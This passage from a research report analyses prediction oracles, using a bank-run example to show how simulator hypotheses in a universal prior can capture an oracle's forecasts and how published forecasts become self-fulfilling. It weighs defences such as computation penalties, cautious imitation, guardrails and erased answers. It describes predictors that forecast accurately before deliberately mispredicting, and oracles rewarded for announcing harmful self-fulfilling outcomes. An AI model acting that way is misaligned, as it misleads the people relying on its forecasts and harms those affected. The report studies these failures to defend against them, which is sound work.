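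Rotation also worked poorly in a more complicated simulation of a news service. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that. A weak system may therefore look safe only because it hasn't yet learned to exploit its influence.

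### Competitors with the same false belief

Even if training gives the oracles the intended incentives, competition won't correct a belief they all share. Suppose the regulator consults two copies of a captured oracle. A simulator hypothesis has 8/9 of the weight and puts the chance of a run at 95% with a loan and 5% without one. The true hypothesis has the remaining 1/9 and puts the chance at 30% with a loan and 90% without one. Both copies therefore forecast 88% with a loan and 14% without. The regulator decides against a loan, and the actual chance of a run is 90%.

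If one copy had forecast the true 90% for leaving the bank alone, it would have gained 1.14 points on average and the other would have lost the same amount. But both copies believe the chance is 14%, so each expects to lose 1.14 points by forecasting 90% and has no incentive to correct the error.

The zero-sum score also hides the error from the regulator, because both captured copies score zero, as two perfectly informed oracles would. The captured copies' ordinary quadratic scores would average −0.32, compared with 0.82 for an accurate forecast. The regulator should therefore record the ordinary scores, even if it doesn't use them as rewards, though they will show the error only after the simulators have interfered.

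A short list of allowed answers can limit the harm without changing the oracle's belief. If the newspaper prints the captured forecast of 81% for the original bank, the chance of a run rises to 83%. If the highest answer on the list is 50%, the captured oracle prints 50%, and the chance is 47.6%, which is much better but still far above 10%. A poorly chosen list could make things worse. An oracle that could print only "run" or "no run" would print "run", and the chance would rise to 94.6%.

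### Would different priors help?

A second oracle with a different prior might not share the false belief. Suppose the regulator's second oracle is free of capture and correctly forecasts a 30% chance of failure with a loan and 90% without. The first oracle's forecast for leaving the bank alone is still 14%. If the regulator follows Hudson's rule and believes the more favourable forecast for each action, it will leave the bank alone, because 14% is the lowest forecast it has. Averaging the forecasts leads to the same choice, since it gives 59% with a loan and 52% without. The bank will then probably fail, even though the accurate oracle wins the competition.

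Hudson's proof rules this out by assuming that every oracle knows the true probabilities. An oracle that knew them would expect to lose by being too optimistic, but a captured oracle doesn't expect to lose, so nothing deters it.

The reward for influence also returns when the oracles have different beliefs. Suppose the regulator must choose between the loan, with a 30% chance of a run, and a merger, with a 50% chance. Simulators have led one oracle to forecast a 95% chance of a run under the merger, though its forecast for the loan is correct. If its accurate rival reports honestly, the regulator makes the loan and both oracles score zero. But if the rival forecasts 29% for the merger, the merger looks slightly safer than the loan, and the regulator chooses it. The rival then loses 0.09 points for its own error and gains 0.41 from the captured oracle's larger error.

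Competition removes the reward for influence when the oracles have the same beliefs, but a second oracle can reveal capture only if its beliefs differ. It may be better to score the second oracle separately and use it as a check. If the captured program is three bits shorter than the true one under one oracle's prior and three bits longer under the other's, their forecasts are 81% and 19%. A gap that large would give the regulator a reason to investigate before acting, though it wouldn't show which oracle was right.

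Agreement between the forecasts would be less informative. If the captured program had a lead of three bits under one prior and two under the other, the forecasts would be 81% and 74%, which could easily be mistaken for independent confirmation. Kosoy's argument suggests this could happen even with quite different systems, if both favour simple explanations of their own observations.

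## Defences against simulator hypotheses

A second oracle can expose capture only if simulators do worse under its prior than under the first oracle's. More direct defences change the prior so that simulator hypotheses never gain much weight, or change how the oracle turns its hypotheses into an answer. Proposals of both kinds face serious objections. Even a perfect defence would not prevent self-fulfilling predictions, because it would correct only the oracle's beliefs, and a published forecast can start a bank run when those beliefs are correct.

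### Charging for computation

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, so the obvious fix is to penalise running time as well as length. Suppose a program loses one bit for each doubling of its running time. If the captured program with the three-bit lead takes a thousand times as long as the true one, it loses about ten more bits, and the oracle's forecast falls from 81% to 10.6%.

But the true program is also slow, because it has to run our physics until someone installs the newspaper's feed. If the simulators' universe takes less computation to run than ours, and they simulate only what the oracle sees, the penalty favours their program. If the captured program is a thousand times faster than the true one, instead of a thousand times slower, its lead grows to 13 bits and the forecast is almost exactly 90%.

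A strict time limit would exclude both programs. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers a prior that covers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The guarantee about total loss would then hold only relative to programs within those limits. Another commenter objected that our universe takes far too much computation to fit. The remaining programs would be shortcuts that happen to predict well, and one of them might be a general predictor with its own prior and perhaps its own goals. It could forecast accurately for any length of time before deliberately making a false prediction.

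The limit's defender answered that most science outside particle physics also consists of shortcuts, and thought that the shortest program for a shortcut would almost never be one that runs a general predictor to find it. The critic replied that a general predictor can be much shorter than a description of a moderately complex world. The critic seems right that such a predictor could survive, since the guarantee doesn't determine when the losses come.

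A subtler proposal appears in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post that announces a paper on cautious imitation. It splits each hypothesis into the physics of a universe and a rule that picks the oracle's observations out of that universe. It penalizes the physics for length, as before, but penalizes the rule mainly for computation and exempts a generous number of the rule's bits from the length penalty. Much of the simulators' advantage came from the bits that the true program needs to find one cable in a whole universe. If the exemption is large enough to cover those bits and applies to every hypothesis, that advantage disappears.

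Another commenter had tried something similar and run into trouble with giant universes that perform every possible computation, because the generous rule could pick out any computation in them. The proposer replied that this would take a longer description than writing the computation down as physics. The commenter also worried that simulators could exploit any remaining difference between the prior people write down and the right one. The proposer thought many such differences would be harmless, because simulators who evolved in universes that a biased prior favours would tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets.

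### Leaving the simulators out

Telling the oracle to drop every hypothesis that involves simulators would remove capture, but the editor has no way to write that instruction. A hypothesis is a program, and nothing in its code marks part of the output as the work of simulators. A filter against programs in which intelligent beings write the oracle's data would also remove the true program, because journalists write the headlines. So would a filter against data that comes from a computer, because the bank's computers produce the deposit figures.

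In the comments on *Changing my mind*, one participant suggests that the predictor refuse to cooperate with simulators. Simulators gain only if the predictor responds to them, so they have no reason to simulate an agent that would never give in. On this view, the problem may lie less in the agent's beliefs than in its decision theory, the rules it uses to choose an action given those beliefs.

Another participant objected that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that the model comes from the prior. A captured agent may come to expect most of its options to end badly without noticing a threat that it could refuse. The objection is even stronger for an oracle, because its whole job is to report what it expects.

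### Weighing hypotheses by what is at stake

In the alien-treaty story, the disaster came partly from asking for a bare probability. The story's source, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, recommends weighing each possibility by how much the decision would matter if it were true. The author thinks there is a decent chance of being in a short simulation that ends with a thank-you message in the sky, but would turn down a $100 bet on seeing it, because money is worthless to someone whose simulation is about to end. The author therefore bets almost as if living in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating.

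For the oracle, let $m_k$ measure how much its answer matters if hypothesis $k$ is true. With $w_k'$ as the weight of hypothesis $k$ after the data $D$, the answer becomes

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k'\,m_k\,P_k(\text{run}\mid D)}{\sum_k w_k'\,m_k}.$$

If the answer matters fifty times as much in the real world as in the simulation, the forecast falls from 81% to 21%, and if it matters ten thousand times as much, to 10.1%.

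Finding $m_k$ is difficult because the oracle still has to identify which programs describe short simulations. It also needs someone's values to decide what matters. If it learned people's values from its data, simulators could manipulate it by tampering with that part of the data.

Simulators might also make decisions inside their simulations matter more. The post acknowledges that some simulations could be vast, or that their inhabitants could earn rewards in the outer universe. It argues that decisions in an outer universe that enormous would matter even more, so base realities should still outweigh simulations. This is plausible as a rough comparison, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular hypothesis.

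A comment on *Formal Solution* supports the same kind of weighting for a different reason. Simulators gain an advantage by identifying important decisions and simulating only those. A predictor that gave extra weight to cases where its own answer had large consequences would cancel this advantage, but it would have to judge importance as accurately as the simulators do.

### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

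An agent may be able to limit the damage without knowing which of its hypotheses involve simulators. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that adds hypotheses to a set, starting with the most heavily weighted, until the set covers a fixed share of the total weight, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across that set. When a mentor might do much better, or every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the agent can hand the decision to the mentor.

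Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before. The result covers any event that is easy enough to compute, even if nobody has described it to the agent. Its main assumption is that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to probabilities. Its system imitates a person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis gives to the person taking it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. If the person's true policy is among the hypotheses, requests for help become rare, and events that would have been extremely unlikely with the person always in charge remain unlikely with the imitator.

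For a sealed forecast about the bank, the true program gives a run a probability of 10%, and the captured program gives it 90%. The lower of the two programs' probabilities is 10% for a run and also 10% for no run. These add up to 20%, which leaves 80% unassigned. An oracle that abstains whenever much is unassigned would give no forecast here. In the years before the simulators interfere, the two programs agree, so nothing is unassigned and the oracle answers normally.

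The rule works only if the true program is among the leading hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues include a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The true program has a ninth of the weight, so $\alpha$ can't exceed one ninth here. If the designers set $\alpha$ to 0.01, the theorem gives at least a 91% chance that the true program always stays on the list. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer, but it keeps bad hypotheses on the list longer. With 0.01, the captured program stays on the list through three calm days, so the oracle abstains on the first four days of the bad week, and by then the crisis may be over.

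Their general limit on disagreement is much looser, allowing this oracle about 700 million forecasts with 80% left over. Cohen and colleagues also tested their imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it had about half a million hypotheses about how an employee chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. This suggests that the limit is far too pessimistic about ordinary hypotheses, but the experiment didn't include any deceptive ones.

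A commenter on *Formal Solution* described a harder case. Suppose there are N hypotheses, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On each decision, a single hypothesis disagrees with all the others. That hypothesis is usually wrong, but on one decision it is the correct one and all the others make the same disastrous prediction. The system can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it may have to request help N times. The number of requests is inversely proportional to the true hypothesis's weight, which the commenter thought was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

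One co-author found such a case far-fetched. Most wrong hypotheses would fail on their first few sentences of real text, so the true one would gain weight quickly. The remaining hypotheses would be those that can predict correctly, including any that would start making false predictions only later.

The number of requests therefore depends on how much weight deceptive hypotheses have compared with the true one. Another commenter sketched a voting rule for yes-or-no predictions in which the number of requests grows roughly with this ratio. A three-bit lead gives a ratio of 8, which is manageable. The first commenter thought the ratio might well be $2^{100}$ or more. Nobody has settled the underlying comparison of program lengths, so there is no guarantee yet that the consensus rule needs only a manageable number of requests.

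Abstaining also gives simulators some influence. They can't make the oracle print a false number, but they can make it print nothing by disagreeing with the true program on an important question. The same commenter worried that every cautious system might block at once. If all the country's banks and regulators used similar oracles, they could all lose their forecasts when they most needed them.

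### What perfect beliefs leave undecided

Suppose one of these defences works completely. Simulator hypotheses have no weight, and the oracle knows the original bank's response function exactly. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are then all honest answers, because each will be accurate once people read it. The oracle's beliefs give it no reason to prefer the harmless forecast of 10%, and an oracle that maximises its quadratic score will still announce that a run is certain.

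The consensus rule doesn't prevent this. Suppose two hypotheses about the depositors remain. On one, they react to the headline itself. On the other, a few people react to the headline and the rest react to the queue. The hypotheses describe different mechanisms but predict the same chance of a run after every possible headline:

| Forecast the newspaper might print | Chance of a run if people follow the headline | Chance of a run if people follow the queue | Probability left over |
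|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 35.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 94.6% | 0 |

The hypotheses agree in every row, so the oracle never abstains. It can print 100% even though, under every hypothesis, a run will be 94.6% likely once it does. More caution about the depositors wouldn't help, because the hypotheses agree on how they will behave and are right.

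The editor could add a separate rule to leave the page blank whenever a question has several fixed points. That would keep the chance of a run at 10%, but it would do so with or without the consensus rule.

Cohen et al.'s complete designs do more than the consensus rule alone because they include a person to defer to. If the imitator copies a human forecaster who would print 10%, it will usually print 10% too. Her judgement then determines which fixed point is chosen, but the imitator's forecasts will be no better than hers. The guarantee about unlikely events also assumes that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. That assumption would fail if depositors trusted a machine more than a newspaper columnist.

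The pessimistic agent can also avoid starting a run if its headlines have never started one before. Cohen and Hutter's proof uses a hypothesis that matches the true one until the unprecedented event happens, then predicts that the agent will never receive reward again. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep this hypothesis on its list, it will avoid the event or leave the decision to its mentor. Like a captured program, the hypothesis fits all past data and then departs from the truth, but it makes the agent more careful.

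This protection weakens once a headline has started a bank run. A run on one particular bank may still be unprecedented, but a more specific event generally takes longer to describe, so the copy that warns against it has less weight. The agent must then be more pessimistic to keep that copy on the list.

### Scientist AI

Of the recent designs, Scientist AI comes closest to addressing both failures. Bengio and colleagues explicitly address performative prediction, but they assume the prior is sound. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) as a new mathematical framework for safe AI. The paper argues that a design is safe, but it specifies some components only as lists of requirements, without an algorithm. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, critics doubt that the approach would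 be as technically solid in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive in time to matter.

The design addresses the reward for influence with what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. Developers never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, and they must not choose between versions of it by comparing their accuracy after deployment. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* introduces the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also tries to make a prediction, which he can help to make come true. An oracle that gains nothing by influencing the outcome has no reason to announce that a run is certain, but it must still give some forecast.

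The predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, so it can estimate the chance of a bank run after each possible headline. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the "Scaffold", then chooses among the fixed points (forecasts that would be accurate once published) using criteria that people have written down and can audit. These criteria settle the choice between 10% and 90% because somebody has to state in them which result is better.

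If there is no fixed point, the Scaffold can choose a number with approximately the smallest error. At the bank with the deposit guarantee, that number is just under 30%. The regulator then does nothing, and the chance of a run is 40%, so the forecast is about ten points too low. A forecast of 30% would be 25 points too high, but it would trigger the guarantee and cut the chance of a run to 5%, so choosing the more accurate number makes a run eight times as likely.

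Another check, a "Guardrail", uses the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose the harm is a run on the original bank, the chance of a run is 10% if no answer is given, and the limit is a threefold increase in the odds. A forecast of 10% passes because it leaves the odds unchanged. A forecast of 90% is blocked because it would raise the chance to 90%, which multiplies the odds by 81. People still have to name the harm and set the limit.

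All of these components rely on the predictor's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior and the dataset are neutral, and they exclude cases where someone has engineered either one to steer people towards harm. Their main theorem concerns predictors that become dangerous by departing from the posterior, the beliefs that follow from the prior and the data. A captured posterior is already distorted, so an oracle can match it exactly and still give a false forecast. The theorem also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors, whereas simulators may need only one false forecast in a decisive week.

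The way the design labels data doesn't remove capture either. The design would record that a bank reported a rise in withdrawals, without treating the rise itself as a fact. This protects the oracle from careless or dishonest sources in the real world, but simulators can copy the reports along with their labels, so their hypothesis fits the labelled data just as well.

The "Explainer" may be the most useful component against capture. It proposes plain-language statements that could account for the data, and the predictor assigns probabilities to these statements and can use them to reach its forecast. If a forecast depended on simulators, a statement about them should appear among the explanations, where an auditor could find it. This would be much easier than searching the code of unlabelled programs. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might encode beliefs it can't express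 in such statements, and an auditor would never see those beliefs.

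## When both failures occur together

Capture and the effects of publication can each make the other worse. Simulators can give the oracle false beliefs about the effects of its own answers. Depositors who act on a captured forecast can make it come true, so the outcome no longer counts against the hypothesis behind it.

### Simulators who react to the answer

In most of the bank examples so far, the simulators showed a bank run regardless of the oracle's forecast. In the alien-treaty story from *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, the simulators made the outcome depend on the oracle's answer, so the oracle ended up with a false response function.

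The response function that Oesterheld and colleagues use is already an average over whatever the oracle is unsure about, and that includes which hypothesis produces its data. If hypothesis $k$ has weight $w_k$ and response function $f_k$, the believed response function is

$$\hat f(p) = \sum_k w_k f_k(p),$$

and simulators may have chosen one of the $f_k$.

The guarantee for erased answers relies on the outcome not depending on what the oracle wrote. Capture weakens this guarantee because simulators can read everything inside their simulation, including a forecast in a locked drawer. The captured oracle in the erasure examples reported its beliefs honestly because its simulators ignored what it wrote.

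Suppose the simulators' program has the three-bit lead, and the true chance of a run is 10% when nobody reads the forecast. In the simulation, a run is certain if the oracle writes 100% and has a 50% chance otherwise. An oracle that maximises its expected quadratic score will write 100%, because it expects 0.80 points for that forecast and only 0.50 for its best alternative, 46%. The simulators get the forecast they want by making the outcome more predictable when the oracle gives that forecast.

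A program like this may be longer than one whose simulators ignore the answer, because it has to send the answer into their universe as well as read data out. In the alien-treaty story, the program doesn't have to send the answer in, because the simulators run the oracle themselves.

### From a 9% weight to a 90% forecast

If the newspaper prints the forecast, simulators can do a lot of damage without reacting to it. The following calculation is an illustration made for this report, not a published result.

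At the original bank, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once printed. Suppose a hostile hypothesis puts the chance of a run at 90% whatever the newspaper prints. It has weight $w$, and the true response function has the rest. The believed response function is

$$\hat f(p) = (1-w)f(p) + 0.9w.$$

Subtracting $p$ and substituting the formula for $f$ gives

$$\hat f(p) - p = -(p-0.9)\,\bigl[\,1.5(1-w)(p-0.1)(p-0.6) + w\,\bigr].$$

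The right-hand side is zero at $p = 0.9$ for every $w$, so 90% is always self-consistent. Any other self-consistent forecast must make the square bracket zero:

$$(p-0.1)(p-0.6) = -\frac{w}{1.5(1-w)}.$$

The left-hand side has a minimum of −0.0625 at 35%, halfway between 10% and 60%. The equation therefore has a solution only if $w/(1-w)$ is at most 1.5 × 0.0625 = 0.09375, which means $w$ is at most about 8.6%. For larger $w$, 90% is the only self-consistent forecast by the oracle's calculation.

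Below 8.6% the oracle still has several forecasts to choose from. Suppose it starts with the number it would report if nobody were going to read it, then applies $\hat f$ repeatedly until the forecast settles:

| Weight of the hostile hypothesis | Self-consistent forecasts | Forecast the oracle prints | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10%, 60%, 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 11.4%, 58.6%, 90% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
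| 5% | 18.4%, 51.6%, 90% | 18.4% | 14.7% |
| 8% | 28.3%, 41.7%, 90% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 9% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the hostile hypothesis's weight from 8% to 9% takes the bank from probably surviving to probably failing. The hostile program can have this effect even if it is three bits longer than the true one. It then has a ninth of the total weight, which raises a sealed forecast only to 19% but the printed one to 90%.

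This result requires both failures. With true beliefs, the same oracle would forecast 10%. If its beliefs were captured but its forecast were sealed, the number would be somewhat too high, but it would not make the bank any more likely to fail.

Heitzig proposes having the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one, to stop it choosing among self-consistent answers. The oracle must give the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities readers could bring about by acting on any part of it. For a simple question, under a mild assumption, this set is the interval from the forecast for the case where nobody reads it to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach.

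At the original bank, an oracle with true beliefs would report a single figure, 10%. An oracle that put 9% of the weight on the hostile hypothesis would report "17% to 90%". The rule gives the oracle no choice about what to report, but it relies on the oracle's own estimate of the response function, which is the part that simulators have distorted. The interval is still better than reporting 90% alone. If depositors acted on its midpoint, the chance of a run would be about 52%, and a week without a run would cut the odds of the hostile hypothesis by a factor of nearly five.

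### Why the outcomes don't correct it

Once the newspaper prints 90%, the hostile hypothesis and the true one both assign a 90% probability to a run. A week with a run multiplies both weights by 0.9, and a quiet week multiplies both by 0.1, so the odds between them never change. After ten years of these headlines, the hostile hypothesis would have the same weight it started with, and the oracle would have an excellent record.

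Ordinary capture doesn't last like this. One calm day erased the captured program's three-bit lead, and at the bank with a single fixed point, the outcomes also soon counted against the simulators.

Evidence will count against a hostile hypothesis unless it gives the same chance of a run as the true response function at the forecast the newspaper prints. If it does, the average of the two hypotheses also equals the true chance, so a self-consistent forecast there must be a real fixed point, one that real depositors would make true.

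Hostile hypotheses can be slightly off and still last a long time. Suppose one gives an event an 80% chance and has 15% of the weight. If the oracle prints about 86% and the true chance is about 87%, the hypothesis's odds take about 36 weeks to halve.

A hypothesis that starts below the threshold can also cross it by luck. With a weight of about 1.1%, it moves the printed forecast only to 11.5%, and the true chance of a run is 10.7%. But if a run does happen, the hypothesis's weight rises to about 8.6%, and the oracle prints 90% the next time a similar bank comes up. From then on, the outcomes give the oracle no reason to revise its forecast.

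Under the real probabilities, the expected odds for the hostile hypothesis next week equal this week's odds. The chance that they ever reach 0.09375 by luck is therefore at most the starting odds divided by 0.09375. This bound is about 1% for a program ten bits longer than the true one.

Merton made the closest earlier statement of the general point when he wrote that the apparent success of a self-fulfilling prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error". He gave the example of white trade unionists who excluded Black workers because they believed them to be strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers could find jobs only where there was a strike, so as long as the exclusion lasted, the unionists' own observations seemed to confirm their belief. The evidence against it came from industries where unions did admit Black workers, because Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared there.

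*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* includes misunderstanding in its definition, so at least some of the people involved must think that the belief merely reflected reality, when it actually helped to create it. Depositors who see the run as proof of the oracle's foresight make this mistake. The oracle mostly doesn't, because it gives 91% of its weight to the correct account, in which the headline matters, and only 9% to the hostile hypothesis. It still prints 90% because that small error has removed every other answer it could honestly give.

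### What an erased week reveals

The hostile hypothesis and the true one disagree about a week when nobody reads the forecast. At the threshold, where the hostile hypothesis has a weight of 8.6%, the erased forecast is

$$0.914\times 10\% + 0.086\times 90\% \approx 17\%.$$

This is still seven points above the true 10% chance of a run that week, so erasure doesn't remove the initial distortion. But the outcome now provides evidence. If the week is quiet, the hostile hypothesis's weight falls from 8.6% to about 1%, and forecasts of 11.4% and 58.6% become self-consistent again. A run would raise the weight to 46%, but it is nine times less likely than a quiet week. On average, each erased week shifts the odds by about 2.5 bits towards the truth.

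Medical researchers have used a similar method to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of believing in it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* describes one design in which some patients know they are getting a painkiller, while others receive it through a drip without being told. The difference in pain between the two groups measures the effect of the belief.

Another method is to manipulate the belief directly, as psychologists did when they told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had exceptional promise. The editor could print 10% for a week, whatever the oracle had forecast. If depositors responded as the curve implies, this would be as informative as an erasure. But *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* warns that people in experiments often expect to be deceived. After months of 90% headlines, depositors might not believe a sudden 10%.

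Erasures may also come too slowly. If the newspaper asks about the bank once a week and erases one answer in a thousand, it will wait about 19 years on average for the evidence it needs. Erasing one answer in ten would cut the wait to ten weeks.

The bank may remain in danger even after the hostile hypothesis has lost its weight. Merton argued that people break such a vicious circle by abandoning the belief that started it. That isn't enough at the original bank, because 90% is also a fixed point of the true response function. An oracle that starts its search from last week's headline will stay there. To return to a low forecast, it must start from the number it would give if nobody read it.

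Simulators could also prepare for erasures. Suppose their hypothesis puts the chance of a run at 90% when the newspaper prints a number and at 10% when it leaves a blank. Erased weeks then provide no evidence against the hypothesis, and an oracle that prints self-consistent forecasts stays at 90%. A counterfactual oracle does much better because it accurately forecasts 10% for erased weeks, and printing that number leaves the chance of a run at 10%.

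Heitzig objects to counterfactual forecasts because anyone who reads one knows they aren't in the world it describes. But in this example, leaving out readers' reactions also keeps simulators' false claims about those reactions out of the forecast.

### How much depends on the example

The 8.6% figure comes from one invented curve. If depositors' reactions departed from the printed forecast half as much (0.75 instead of 1.5 in the formula), the threshold would be about 4.5%. At a bank whose only fixed point is 10%, a hostile hypothesis can still distort the forecast, but outcomes would refute it if it predicted 90%.

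The calculation also assumes that the oracle reports self-consistent forecasts. An oracle that maximises its quadratic score would instead announce that a run is certain, as it would even with perfect beliefs. Outcomes would then count very slightly against the hostile hypothesis, halving its odds about once a year, but this would not help depositors.

The largest assumption is that the hostile hypothesis already has several per cent of the weight. The algebra doesn't show that simulators would have that much, and the disputes about program length leave open whether they would have any noticeable share. But the same algebra applies without simulators. If an oracle gave 9% of its weight to a mistaken economic theory on which the bank will fail whatever anyone prints, the newspaper would publish the same 90%.
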